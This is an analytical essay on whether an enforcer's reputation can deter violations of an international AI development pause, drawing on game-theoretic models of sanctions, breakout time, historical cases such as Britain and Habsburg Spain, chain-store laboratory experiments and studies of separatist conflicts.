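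A government's willingness to punish a violation may last only while the violation is reversible. It might pay $70 billion to stop a dangerous training run, but not once the run has succeeded and sanctions can no longer change the result. Its record of punishing completed violations may therefore be weak evidence of whether it would interrupt one in progress.

High stakes don't guarantee a credible response, because responding may be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting recovers some influence over the outcome, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely.

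In Gan's illustrative example, survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the outcome is worth another 4. If the second country restarts, it can expect half of that control, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 20% to 40%. Given the 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the expected control is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and reduces expected survival value by 0.2, a total loss of 0.8, so it is worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, it would not be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe in a race were above about 53%.

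Gan also tests a scenario in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than restart, and the violator knows it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race less dangerous.

### Violations that take months

If a violation takes months, the enforcer can respond in stages, such as demanding an inspection, then stopping chip sales, then cutting off trade. Each stage gives the enforcer another chance to show resolve to the same violator. With six stages, a 10% prior belief among potential violators that the enforcer is tough can be enough to deter the first step if b is below about 0.68 at every stage. If b is 0.9 throughout, that prior must be at least 53%.

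This calculation spreads the prize evenly across the stages, but a decisive violation may deliver all of it at the end. Suppose completing a six-month violation is worth $200 billion, and the enforcer imposes a $50 billion penalty each month. A state that expects all six penalties, or $300 billion, will not start. If it starts because it doubts the threat, then after three penalties it faces only another $150 billion and does better to finish. The enforcer has to convince the state early, or offer to reverse the earlier penalties if it stops.

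Stages can also help the violator. Treisman's argument implies that an enforcer facing other challengers may rationally tolerate a limited demand, even from a state with unlimited aims. An undeclared data center or a refused inspection might not seem worth a trade war. A violator could make considerable progress through such steps before the enforcer recognized a decisive violation.

### Abandoning the agreement as a response

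Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose making defection unattractive without relying on sanctions. They would add a secure processor to AI chips so that a country can prove facts about how it uses them. If one side broke the agreement, the other could detect it quickly and abandon the limits too, so the first to defect would have little time to build a lead.

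In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1. Defecting starts a race and is worth W × (1 − q) × h, where W is the value of winning, q is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and h is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. The agreement is stable when defecting is worth less than 1.

If W is 1.5 and q is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as h, the defector's chance of winning, is below 74%. If the countries are equally matched and defection is detected immediately, h would be close to 50% and defection would be worth about 0.68. If detection is slow enough for the defector to build up a 90% chance of winning, defection would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would fail.

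The result is sensitive to W, which represents how much governments want to win. Aarne and Petrie think 1.5 is a reasonable value, but say W could be between 2 and 10 if states valued additional territory and resources in proportion to their amount. If W were 5, the agreement would be stable only when the chance of catastrophe in a race was above 60%, even if violations were detected immediately.

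The model has two players and treats every detected breach as the end of the agreement. With three or more members, abandoning the limits in response to one violator would also release the members that had complied. The model also values losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic and can make defection look less tempting than it is. If losing were worth 0.3, the highest safe value of h would fall from 74% to about 68%.

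That assumption also explains why Aarne and Petrie reach a different conclusion from Gan about dangerous races. In their model, a higher risk of catastrophe always makes the agreement more stable, because it makes defection less attractive while the other side's response stays automatic. In Gan's model, the other side chooses whether to race. A country that loses the race may still survive, so when racing is dangerous enough, it prefers to let the violator go ahead. This seems more realistic, because a government that considers a race likely to kill everyone can't easily persuade a violator that it will join one.

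Fast detection also helps little if a country can gain a decisive advantage within hours. Aarne and Petrie considered this not particularly plausible in 2025, but they say that agreements based only on verification would become unstable if key states believed it was possible. Chips that enforced the rules automatically might then work better. However, a country that secretly bypassed those controls could gain a longer lead while its rivals worked out how to unlock their own chips.

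### Response time and breakout time

Breakout time is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which it can no longer be undone. To stop a decisive violation, an enforcer has to detect it, decide how to respond, and have the response take effect within that time. If breakout takes eight months, detection takes five, and the response takes two, the enforcer has a month to spare. If detection takes seven months instead, the response comes a month too late, however determined the enforcer is.

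Gan applies this comparison to a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the main example, a follower that secretly resumes development needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with the paused leader because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position when the follower catches up.

The time available to detect a violation shrinks even if both countries comply. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the beginning to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

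These figures come from assumptions about a hypothetical race, and whether a violation is decisive depends on how breakout is defined. In Gan's simulation, if the leader waits out the full three-year pause, the follower overtakes it temporarily, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. The follower's violation would therefore not settle the outcome if breakout means reaching the most advanced AI first.

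Deterring a violation also takes less monitoring than reliably stopping one. With Gan's example payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough at the start of the pause to make a secret advance no better than compliance. But a government that violated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping timely detection. Even the most monitoring that both countries would willingly pay for would miss about half of attempts. Missing that many might be tolerable for small breaches, but it is a serious weakness when one successful violation settles the outcome.

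Delays after detection also shorten the time the agreement can last. In the main example, both countries can sustain the agreement until about month 19 if the leader restarts immediately after detecting a violation. A one-month delay shortens this to about month 15, and a two-month delay to month 11. Reputation could therefore matter even when the enforcer's own interests give it enough reason to act, because a potential violator that expects months of hesitation may think it has time to finish.

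## Game theory on challengers of unequal power

The states able to break an AI agreement would differ in how much damage they could do to an enforcer that punished them, whereas challengers in the models so far are mostly interchangeable. An enforcer that uses up its strength punishing one state may have little left to threaten the next.

### An enforcer that can run out of strength

Treisman adds this problem to a game with an enforcer and two challengers who move in turn. A challenger who complies loses t, and the enforcer gains t. If a challenger refuses, the enforcer either yields or fights. Each side loses k in a fight. A tough enforcer also takes t by force, while a weak one gets nothing.

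A weak enforcer yields to the second challenger, as it would to any final challenger, while a tough enforcer fights only if t is more than k. A challenger that believes the enforcer is tough with probability p expects to lose p(t + k) by refusing and t by complying, so it complies if t is no more than kp/(1 − p).

When the first challenger refuses, a weak enforcer can fight to appear tough. It loses k by fighting and gains t from the second challenger, so bluffing is worthwhile if t is at least k. Fighting for reputation can therefore deter when t lies between k and kp/(1 − p). If k is 1 and p is 0.6, the range is 1 to 1.5. If t is below 1, even a tough enforcer wouldn't fight. If t is above 1.5, complying means giving up so much that a 60% chance of facing a tough enforcer isn't enough to secure compliance, and a weak enforcer bluffs at most part of the time.

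The range disappears if p is below 0.5, so the model applies only to enforcers that observers already expect to fight. Treisman considers this the usual case in international relations, since a state will almost certainly respond to an attack on its territory. Observers might be less sure at the start that a state would enforce an AI agreement that nobody has enforced yet.

Suppose the first fight weakens the enforcer, so that even a tough one can take only t/d from the second challenger, where d is greater than 1. It will fight again only if t is at least dk. The second challenger also has less to fear, and complies only if t is no more than dkp/(d − p). At d = 1.1, the range of t in which fighting deters shrinks to between 1.1 and 1.32. The range is empty once d exceeds 2p, which is 1.2 here.

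Yielding to the first challenger can then work better than fighting it. Take t = 1.2 and d = 1.25. If a tough enforcer fights the first challenger, it gains 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Fighting the second would then gain it 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, so it wouldn't fight again, and the second challenger refuses to comply. If it yields to the first challenger, it keeps enough strength to fight the second. The second challenger expects to lose 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32 by refusing, so it complies and the enforcer gains 1.2. A weak enforcer can also yield to the first challenger without revealing its weakness, because a tough one would yield too.

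| d | Fighting the first challenger can deter the second when t is | Yielding to the first can deter the second when t is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weakening) | 1 to 1.5 | Exactly 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.32 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1.25 | Never | 1 to 1.25 |
| 1.5 | Never | 1 to 1.5 |

The last column assumes that observers would take an unexpected fight as a sign of toughness. Treisman's main result gives yielding a wider range, 1 to 1.5 at d = 1.25, but it assumes that observers would take such a fight as a sign of weakness, which he concedes may seem unreasonable. If observers believed that, yielding would work over the same range even if fighting didn't weaken the enforcer, so the last column's narrower range is a better guide to the effect of depletion. The word "never" also needs qualifying, because at d = 1.25 a weak enforcer might still bluff some of the time if t is above 1.25, which would sometimes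 deter the second challenger.

For an AI enforcer, d would depend on whom it fought first. Cutting off a middle-sized economy might use up little, while a trade war with a superpower could exhaust stockpiles of scarce parts, public money and allies' patience. Voters can also lose patience. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* describes Schwartz's finding that standing firm and fighting, as the United States did in Vietnam, can cause a backlash that leaves a state less willing to make large sacrifices later.

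Fighting might also make an enforcer stronger. Treisman gives the example of a victor capturing raw materials or factories, and notes that yielding is never the right policy in such cases. A government that lost access to a rival's components would have reason to build its own supply, so an embargo ten years later might hurt it less. This would help little if the second violation came within months of the first.

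### Smaller demands on the strong

An enforcer can also avoid a fight by demanding less of the states that would suffer least from one. Treisman calls this anticipatory appeasement. In the version of his model where the enforcer chooses its demands, the largest demand a challenger will accept is proportional to its cost of fighting.

Suppose p is still 0.6, and the enforcer has not yet fought anyone and would lose 1 in a fight. A challenger that would also lose 1 accepts a demand of up to 1.5. One that would lose 0.8 accepts up to 1.2. One that would lose only 0.5 accepts up to 0.75, but the enforcer wouldn't take a loss of 1 to enforce a demand that small, so it can't credibly demand anything from that challenger.

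An AI agreement could follow this logic by giving the strongest state a higher limit on computing power. Such an agreement might last longer, but it would be loosest for the state whose restraint probably matters most.

Treisman finds that an enforcer expecting a formidable challenger later should be less willing to fight the current one, because even a tough enforcer would save its strength. If d is 1.1 and the largest possible demand is 1.5, fighting the first challenger can deter the second only if the second would lose at least 0.83 in a fight. If that loss is between 0.67 and 0.83, only yielding to the first can deter the second. An enforcer that lets a middle power off to be ready for a superpower may therefore be acting as a resolute government would.

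### Imperial Britain and Habsburg Spain

Treisman's first historical example is Britain, which gave way to the United States in three disputes around 1900. In 1895 President Cleveland threatened to resist British claims in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. A few years later the United States threatened to abandon a treaty with Britain and build a canal across Central America. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada.

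British governments were short of forces. The Boer War drew 300,000 troops to South Africa at its height, and the combined fleets of France and Russia were almost as large as the Royal Navy. In 1898, two years after Britain backed down over Venezuela, a French expedition met a British force at Fashoda in Sudan. The Royal Navy mobilized, and France retreated rather than press its advantage, which suggests that yielding had not ruined Britain's reputation.

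Spain made the opposite choice. In the early 1600s the Duke of Lerma, its chief minister, made peace with England, signed a truce with Dutch rebels and arranged a marriage alliance with France. After 1618 his successors put prestige first. In 1625 the president of Spain's finance council wrote that the lack of money was serious but preserving reputation was more important.

Spain sent troops to Bohemia, but the Dutch refused to extend the truce when it ran out in 1621. Spain then intervened in a succession dispute in the Italian duchy of Mantua, and funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628, took towns in the Rhineland and Brabant in 1629, and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. War taxes helped provoke revolts in Catalonia and Portugal in 1640, and Naples and Sicily revolted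 in 1647.

Treisman presents these stories as illustrations and says they don't test his argument. France may have retreated at Fashoda because the Royal Navy was stronger, whatever it thought of British resolve. The United States made two more demands within seven years of the Venezuelan dispute, although Treisman cites a historian of appeasement, Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that one concession led to harsher demands on another issue. Spain also suffered droughts, plagues and economic depression. The Spanish case still shows how fighting for reputation can fail even if every observer believes in the fighter's resolve, since the Dutch could see that Spain's money and soldiers were elsewhere.

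### What others learn when a strong violator escapes

Observers learn about an enforcer only from choices that a tough enforcer and a weak one would make differently. If even a tough enforcer would spare a nuclear-armed superpower, sparing it reveals little about how the enforcer would treat anyone else.

Treisman applied this to North Korea in 2004, before its first nuclear test. He argued that American concessions to a nuclear-armed North Korea might send all sorts of dangerous messages, but wouldn't suggest that the United States lacked the resolve to fight countries without nuclear weapons. For the same reason, he thinks leaving a war with heavy losses, such as Vietnam, harms a reputation less than leaders fear, because almost any rational government would leave once its losses were high enough.

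Observers can draw very different lessons about an enforcer depending on the challenger's power. For example, suppose they initially think there is a 60% chance that the enforcer is tough. A tough enforcer would punish a middle power 95% of the time and a superpower 10% of the time. A weak one would punish a middle power 30% of the time, as a bluff, and would never punish a superpower.

| What observers see | Belief afterwards that the enforcer is tough |
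|---|---|
| It spares a superpower | 57% |
| It spares a middle power | 10% |
| It punishes a middle power | 83% |
| It punishes a superpower | 100% |

Sparing the superpower barely harms the enforcer's reputation. Punishing the middle power greatly improves that reputation, but raises the superpower's estimate of its own chance of being punished only from 6% to about 8%. The superpower may be fully convinced that the enforcer is tough and still expect to go unpunished.

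Having few potential violators is an even bigger problem for reputation-based deterrence when some of them are too strong to punish. If three states could break an AI agreement and one is too strong, the enforcer's reputation can influence only the other two.

Excusing strong violators is also riskier than the calculation implies. It is safe only if observers agree on which states are too strong to punish, and states near the line will disagree with the enforcer. If observers think a tough enforcer would have punished the violator, letting it off looks like weakness. Treisman admits that if resolve varied by degree, yielding would always reveal that the enforcer wasn't among the most resolute, though he expects the loss of reputation to be slight. Other states also have more reason to acquire nuclear weapons or control of a scarce mineral if these bring immunity from punishment.

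The strongest states are probably also the most likely to be capable of a decisive violation, and Treisman's case for yielding may not apply to such a violation. Yielding might therefore be most dangerous with the state that an enforcer would most like to spare.

### A violator with a reputation of its own

A powerful state may want others to believe that it will never back down. Kreps and Wilson study this in a second model, in which an enforcer repeatedly faces the same challenger and neither knows the other's type. A strong challenger always violates because it gains even if the enforcer punishes it, whereas a weak one loses if punished. Each side can therefore hold out for a while, hoping the other will take it for the strong type and give in.

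The result is a war of attrition. Each round of violation and punishment hurts both sides if they are weak, but giving in hurts more because it settles all the remaining rounds in the other side's favor. As the fight continues, each side grows more confident that the other is strong. If both are weak, one eventually gives in, and it could be either.

The model also predicts which side is likely to give in at the outset. Let p be the chance that the enforcer is tough and q the chance that the challenger is strong. As before, b is a weak challenger's gain divided by its cost of being punished, and a is the enforcer's harm divided by its cost of punishing. When challenges can come at any moment, a weak enforcer may give in immediately if q is above pᶜ, where c = b/[a(1 − b)], and a weak challenger may do so if q is below pᶜ.

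For a middle power with b = 0.5 and a = 2, punishing a violation hurts the enforcer half as much as the violation itself does. If p is 10%, the line is at 32%. If the enforcer also thinks there is only a 5% chance that the middle power is strong, the middle power has an 84% chance of giving in at once.

Punishing a superpower would hurt it less and the enforcer more. If b is 0.75 and a is 1.5, with beliefs still at 10% and 5%, the line falls to 1% and the chance that the enforcer gives in at once is now 55%. This difference comes only from the change in a and b. A challenger that loses little by fighting on needs only a small chance of victory each month to keep going. A weak enforcer therefore rarely gives in during the fight, and its reputation grows slowly as it holds out. To make up for this, it has to give in more often at the start.

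If neither side gives in immediately, the contest can be long. In the middle-power example, with an agreement expected to last 20 years, the contest has an even chance of still going after about seven years. A weak player on either side might hold out for as long as 18 years.

Kreps and Wilson find that a war of attrition requires both sides to have a reputation worth protecting. If each challenger appears only once and all are of the same type, the first has little reason to pretend to be strong, so a weak one nearly always complies. A weak enforcer still fights the first few challenges with substantial probability, to keep later challengers from testing it. A state enforcing an AI agreement would be more likely to face a war of attrition with a major power that it also confronts over trade and territory.

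### Why a weak state may resist a strong enforcer

A strong enforcer can't assume that weaker violators will comply. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) tries to explain why states' threats often fail even though they usually target much weaker opponents. He argues that the weaker state may resist because giving in would make it look easy to bully and invite further demands.

In principle, the stronger state could allow for this by demanding less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that make the stronger state more likely to underestimate how much the target values its own reputation, and so to offer too little. He illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis, when Finland rejected Soviet territorial demands and the Soviet Union went to war.

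*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) tested part of this logic on more than 200 coercive threats. The results support the prediction that states give in more readily when they don't expect future challenges.

That finding fits another explanation equally well. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a weak state may resist even with no hope of building a reputation for toughness, because it expects intolerable demands whether or not it complies. They point to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 after repeatedly seeking assurances that the United States wouldn't try to overthrow its government. In 2011 the United States took part in a military intervention against that government.

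Cebul and colleagues tested their idea on 1,028 Americans in 2018. Participants read about a fictional crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, while others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

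Greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made those promises more believable. Participants were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise. The participants were members of the public imagining a dispute over islands, so the size of these effects may not carry over to governments deciding about AI.

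If either account is right, the timing of a threat to enforce an AI agreement matters. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) distinguishes deterrent threats, which aim to prevent an action, from compellent threats, which aim to make a state give something up or change what it is doing. Scholars widely believe that compellence is harder, and one reason they give is that yielding to a compellent threat invites further demands. Warning a state not to begin a forbidden training run is deterrence, but ordering it to shut down a run already in progress is compellence, and the state may resist partly to avoid being ordered to shut down its data centers next.

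An enforcer therefore benefits from being known to stop punishing once a violator complies, which limits how harsh an example it can make. If it kept sanctions in place for years after a state had shut down its forbidden program, later violators would have reason to fear punishment but not to expect that complying would end it.

### Punishing the strong as a more convincing signal

An enforcer may also have reason to take on the strongest violator first. A weak enforcer can punish a small state as a bluff, so observers can't be sure the punishment shows toughness. It would struggle to sustain a trade war with a superpower. In the earlier calculation, observers' belief that the enforcer was tough rose to 83% when it punished the middle power and to 100% when it punished the superpower.

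The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain uses similar reasoning to explain why American threats often fail. In her book *Cheap Threats*, which Sechser reviews in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, she argues that drones, contractors and borrowed money have made force so cheap for the United States that threatening it no longer shows determination. By her count, 55% of American threats succeeded during the Cold War, when force was more expensive, and 25% afterwards.

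Sechser isn't convinced by the evidence. The comparison covers only 19 cases, and he thinks three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. Without them, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, about the same as afterwards. He also asks why anyone would doubt that a country will use force when doing so demands so little of it. In his view, opponents see that the United States works hard to avoid casualties and conclude that it won't accept the losses of a long ground war. An AI enforcer that imposed only sanctions that were painless for itself could create the same impression.

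Even a strong record of carrying out threats may not be enough to make a state back down. In *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, Chamberlain wrote that the United States had followed through on all its past threats of this kind before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein believed that it would do so again and resisted anyway.

The extra evidence from punishing a superpower is most valuable when the remaining potential violators are hard to deter. For example, the last state able to break the agreement might be a middle power that complies only if it thinks punishment is at least 90% likely. Only a tough enforcer would punish this last challenger, and it would do so 95% of the time. If the middle power has seen the enforcer punish another middle power, it puts the chance of punishment at 78% and violates, but if it has seen the enforcer punish a superpower, it puts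 the chance at 95% and complies.

But this assumes that punishing the superpower left the enforcer as strong as before. If the fight weakened the enforcer so much that even a tough one would now punish a middle power only 80% of the time, the last state violates the agreement anyway.

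## Laboratory games with few and many challengers

In theory, a weak enforcer has more reason to bluff when it will face many challengers in turn than when it will face few. Experimenters have tested this by paying students to play the chain-store game and similar games.

### Four entrants or eight

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) assigned subjects recruited at Princeton University to be entrants or defenders. Each defender met either four or eight entrants, one at a time, and everyone knew the number in advance. When an entrant challenged, the defender could fight or give in, and later entrants saw the choice.

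Each defender had a one-third chance of being "committed", the equivalent of a tough enforcer. Uncommitted, or weak, defenders earned 300 points when an entrant stayed out, 160 when they gave in to a challenge and 70 when they fought. Entrants knew the odds of each type but not which type they faced. Each group played the whole sequence four times.

An uncommitted defender therefore lost 140 points if it gave in to a challenge and 90 more if it fought. Deterring one later entrant more than made up for the extra loss from one fight. Punishment required a smaller sacrifice here than in the earlier $70 billion example.

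| Behavior | Tingley and Walter's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted defender meets the first of four | Fights some of the time | Usually gave in |
| Uncommitted defender meets the first of eight | Always fights | Gave in even more often |
| First of four entrants | 36% challenge | More than 80% challenged |
| First of eight entrants | None challenge | About as many challenged as in the shorter game |
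| Uncommitted defender in a one-shot game | Never fights | Chose to fight 8% of the time |

Doubling the number of entrants did not make defenders bluff more. In the first period, uncommitted defenders facing four entrants fought 24 percentage points more often than those facing eight. In both games, defenders who had not yet backed down fought more against the middle entrants, kept fighting until the next-to-last one, and gave in to the last one.

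Entrants also behaved similarly in the two games. After the first period they challenged less often, and from the third period on they tended to stay out if the defender had never backed down. In the second and third periods, entrants challenged somewhat more often in the shorter game, as the theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than predicted.

The 36% prediction is probably too low for the first of four entrants. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this entrant stays out only if the prior is above b⁴. A weak defender with five entrants left always fights if the prior is at least b⁴, but Tingley and Walter predict that such defenders in the longer game will sometimes give in, so their prior of one-third must be below b⁴. The first of four entrants should therefore always challenge, and a rate above 80% is fairly close to that prediction.

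The result of the longer game is more surprising, because the first three entrants should have stayed out and defenders should have fought any who didn't. The two games looked alike largely because players failed to use the advantage of a long line of challengers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that four challengers are enough for early deterrence.

### When the bluff disappears

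Tingley and Walter also ran follow-up games in which each defender met only one entrant. Uncommitted defenders fought just 8% of the time, so a taste for fighting can't explain most of the fighting in the repeated games. Defenders bluffed when they still had later entrants to deter, even if only a few remained.

This narrows the objection that an AI agreement would have too few potential violators. Having only four challengers does not stop people from bluffing. But a situation in which one state has a single chance to violate, or in which a violation would be so decisive that no later challenge matters, looks more like the one-shot game. Tingley and Walter did not test games with two or three challengers, which may be closest to the number of states able to break an agreement. The last rounds of a longer game are a poor substitute, because a defender with two challengers left may already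 have a record of fighting.

The delay before deterrence took hold also matters more when there are fewer entrants. Suppose the first two challenge and the rest stay out after seeing the defender fight twice. With four entrants, the defender earns 70 + 70 + 300 + 300 = 740 points by bluffing, compared with 640 from giving in every time. With three, bluffing earns 440 points, compared with 480 from giving in. If fighting cost 1.4 times the harm from a challenge, as in the $70 billion example, bluffing would earn more than giving in only with five or more entrants.

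### Players who ignored the future

Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Some looked only at the current round, where giving in earned more. One advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Other defenders fought longer than was optimal under the theory. Tingley and Walter suggest that these players got little feedback on a mistake that cost them little, misunderstood the game, or disliked looking weak.

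Defenders improved somewhat with practice, fighting early entrants more often in later repetitions, but those facing eight entrants still gave in to the first about half the time. First entrants barely changed their behavior. They may have expected some defenders to give in needlessly, or resented earning 95 points for staying out while the defender earned 300.

Reputation did influence later entrants, who challenged more often when a defender had backed down. Defenders who fought in the first period earned less in that period but more afterwards, in both the short and the long game. This comparison probably overstates the value of the first fight, because defenders chose whether to fight, and those who fought early may also have played the later rounds better.

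### Borrowers with something to prove

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a lending game with a similar structure, in which one borrower met eight lenders in turn. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting than by repaying, but a default could scare off later lenders. A borrower who repaid an early loan therefore gave up money to influence later players, as an enforcer does when it punishes an early violator.

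Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, describes the payoffs in the lending game. An ordinary borrower earned 150 for defaulting, 60 for repaying and 10 for getting no loan. Lenders gained 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and earned 10 by refusing, so lending made sense only if they thought repayment was at least 79% likely. Depending on the version, 0%, 10% or 33% of borrowers had payoffs that made them prefer to repay.

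Borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders started with a "homemade" belief that 17% of ordinary borrowers would act as if they preferred to repay. The estimate was about the same in all three versions, including the one where no borrower had payoffs that favored repaying.

If potential violators had a similar belief about governments, fewer challenges might be enough for deterrence. In the earlier example, with a prior of 10% and b = 0.5, deterrence required at least four remaining challenges. If violators also think that 17% of weak enforcers will act tough, the prior rises to about 25%. That is just enough to deter the first of two challengers, if punishing harms the enforcer less than the violation would.

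There are good reasons not to rely on the 17% figure. Camerer and Weigelt estimated it from a single period of each game. *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (Ochs and Neral, 1992) reports a six-round version in which behavior didn't fit an estimate of that size.

Ochs and Neral also reduced the reward for defaulting. In theory, borrowers should have behaved as before and lenders should have lent less often, but neither prediction held. Kreps and Wilson's model makes an equally odd prediction about sanctions. Once challengers start to randomize, they should challenge more often if punishing them harms the enforcer less. Ochs and Neral's results are a reason to distrust that part of the theory, although the broader prediction that people build reputations has held up better.

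Schmidt reanalyzed both sets of data, estimating the share of choices that had to be counted as random under each model. When no borrower had payoffs that favored repaying, the standard theory fitted best if every choice was counted as random. Adding a homemade belief reduced the random share to 48% in the first third of play and 19% in the last third. But the size of such adjustments varied across experimental designs, so it can't safely be applied to governments.

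A single lapse also did less damage than the theory assumes. Lenders occasionally lent to borrowers they had already seen default. Schmidt suggests that people allow for mistakes, so a good reputation can survive one bad action.

### Other chain-store experiments

Jung, Kagel and Levin's *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994) used the eight-entrant game that Tingley and Walter later adapted. It reports that weak defenders often fought every early entrant, even when the experimenters had created no strong defenders. Tingley and Walter note that half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet backed down still fought in the next-to-last period.

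In contrast, *An experimental investigation of market entry problems* (Sundali, 1995) found that deterrence mostly failed. Sundali and Amnon Rapoport ran three experiments based on Selten's game, varying the number of entrants, the size of the payoffs and whether the chain store was anonymous. Some chain stores tried to deter entrants, but entrants still challenged in 459 of 550 trials (83%).

Sundali suggests that deterrence might work with more entrants or larger payoffs. Tingley and Walter's comparison offers little support for the idea that more entrants would help, at least between four and eight. However, their entrants knew that a third of defenders preferred to fight, which gave every defender a better starting reputation than they would have in Selten's game.

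Duman (2020), in *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?*, tested a modified chain-store game on students in Turkey. One version doubled what a defender earned when it chose to be aggressive and the entrant stayed out. Defenders became more aggressive, but entrants did not stay out significantly more often. However, each earlier aggressive choice by a defender cut the odds of entry by about a fifth.

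Tingley and Walter's entrants showed the same tendency. They responded to whether a defender had backed down, but hardly at all to how many entrants it still had to deter. If real challengers wait to see a punishment, unlike those in Kreps and Wilson's model, an enforcer has to build its reputation by punishing someone. An AI agreement with three potential violators leaves the enforcer little time to make up for what it lost by punishing.

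### A challenger that comes back

In Kreps and Wilson's model, one returning challenger is equivalent to a series of different challengers, but this did not hold in the laboratory. *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling, 2011) compared defenders who faced one returning challenger with defenders who faced a series of strangers. Returning challengers tested defenders significantly more often than strangers did.

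Bolton and colleagues attribute the result to defenders being more predictable than the theory assumes, so a returning challenger could learn a lot from one test and use it in the next round. A major power might likewise test the enforcer of an AI agreement early, perhaps with a small violation.

### Students and governments

No chain-store experiment seems to have tested a case where a few challengers differ greatly in power and one successful challenge can ruin the defender. Tingley and Walter mention that repeated fights might weaken a defender's resolve, but they left this out of their design. These games therefore don't directly test Treisman's argument for sparing one challenger to save strength for the next.

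The stakes were also tiny. Tingley and Walter's subjects earned between $18 and $30 for just under an hour. At the exchange rate they report, fighting instead of giving in cost a defender about four and a half cents. A government facing a $70 billion loss would think harder, and its advisers would be less likely to overlook the value of deterring later violations. It would also face objections to the loss from companies and voters, a pressure the student defenders didn't have.

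Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) criticize Jung and colleagues' design for simplifying the available strategies so much that its results are of little use for understanding real markets. The criticism applies at least as strongly to sanctions. A laboratory defender can only fight or give in, but a government can delay, negotiate, impose a partial penalty or deny that a violation took place. Other states may then disagree about whether it backed down.

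Laboratory entrants also know the odds of meeting a committed defender, because the experimenters announce them. They learn about a particular defender only from its earlier choices. States deciding whether to break an AI agreement would have no agreed estimate of those odds, and they would also see outside news of the kind Dilmé and Kolb add to the game. Laboratory results may therefore make reputation look easier to maintain than it would be under an AI agreement.

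Students also get to practice by playing the same game several times, or dozens of times in some lending experiments, while governments may face the first serious violation of an AI agreement only once. The students' first attempts are therefore probably the better guide to what governments would do, and inexperienced defenders usually gave in to the first challenger.

Experiments are still good at isolating causes. Tingley and Walter could change the number of entrants while holding the payoffs and odds constant, which historians can't do with real disputes. Their results are evidence against the claim that people never build reputations in front of a small audience. But the results can't show how many potential violators there must be for reputation to deter violations of an AI agreement, because that depends on governments' costs and beliefs, which experimenters can't set as they do for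 their subjects.

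## Statistical studies of governments and their challengers

Researchers can't assign a real government a number of challengers, so they compare governments that face different numbers of them. Separatist conflicts suit this comparison because one country may have a single separatist region and another may have dozens. When an ethnic group asks for more self-rule, other groups watch whether the government concedes or refuses. India had 22 active self-rule movements in 2012, according to *SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel, 2018).

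### Walter's evidence from separatist conflicts

Barbara Walter, who also ran the experiments with Tingley, argues that governments refuse early separatists to discourage later ones. Using data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, Walter (2006) found in *Building Reputation* that governments were less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had more ethnic groups, and when the land those groups might later claim was more valuable.

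Walter treated every ethnic group as a possible future challenger and recorded the largest concession a government ever made to each movement, on a four-level scale: none, non-territorial reforms (such as language rights), territorial autonomy, and independence. Sambanis and colleagues reproduce the main result, which covers 86 movements in 51 countries. The statistical model gives each movement a score for how much it is likely to win, and each additional ethnic group lowers that score by 0.10 (standard error 0.05).

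If a movement would otherwise have a 41% chance of winning some concession, one additional ethnic group in the country cuts that chance to about 37%, and ten additional groups cut it to about 11%. So even if Walter's estimate is right, a government with three potential challengers would behave much like one with two.

Walter (2006), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, studied the same contest from the challengers' side, using data on ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000. Groups were significantly more likely to seek self-determination if the government had given in to an earlier group. They were also more likely to do so if the government was unlikely to face more challengers afterwards. Kreps and Wilson's model predicts this for the last challenger, when a weak enforcer has nobody left to deter.

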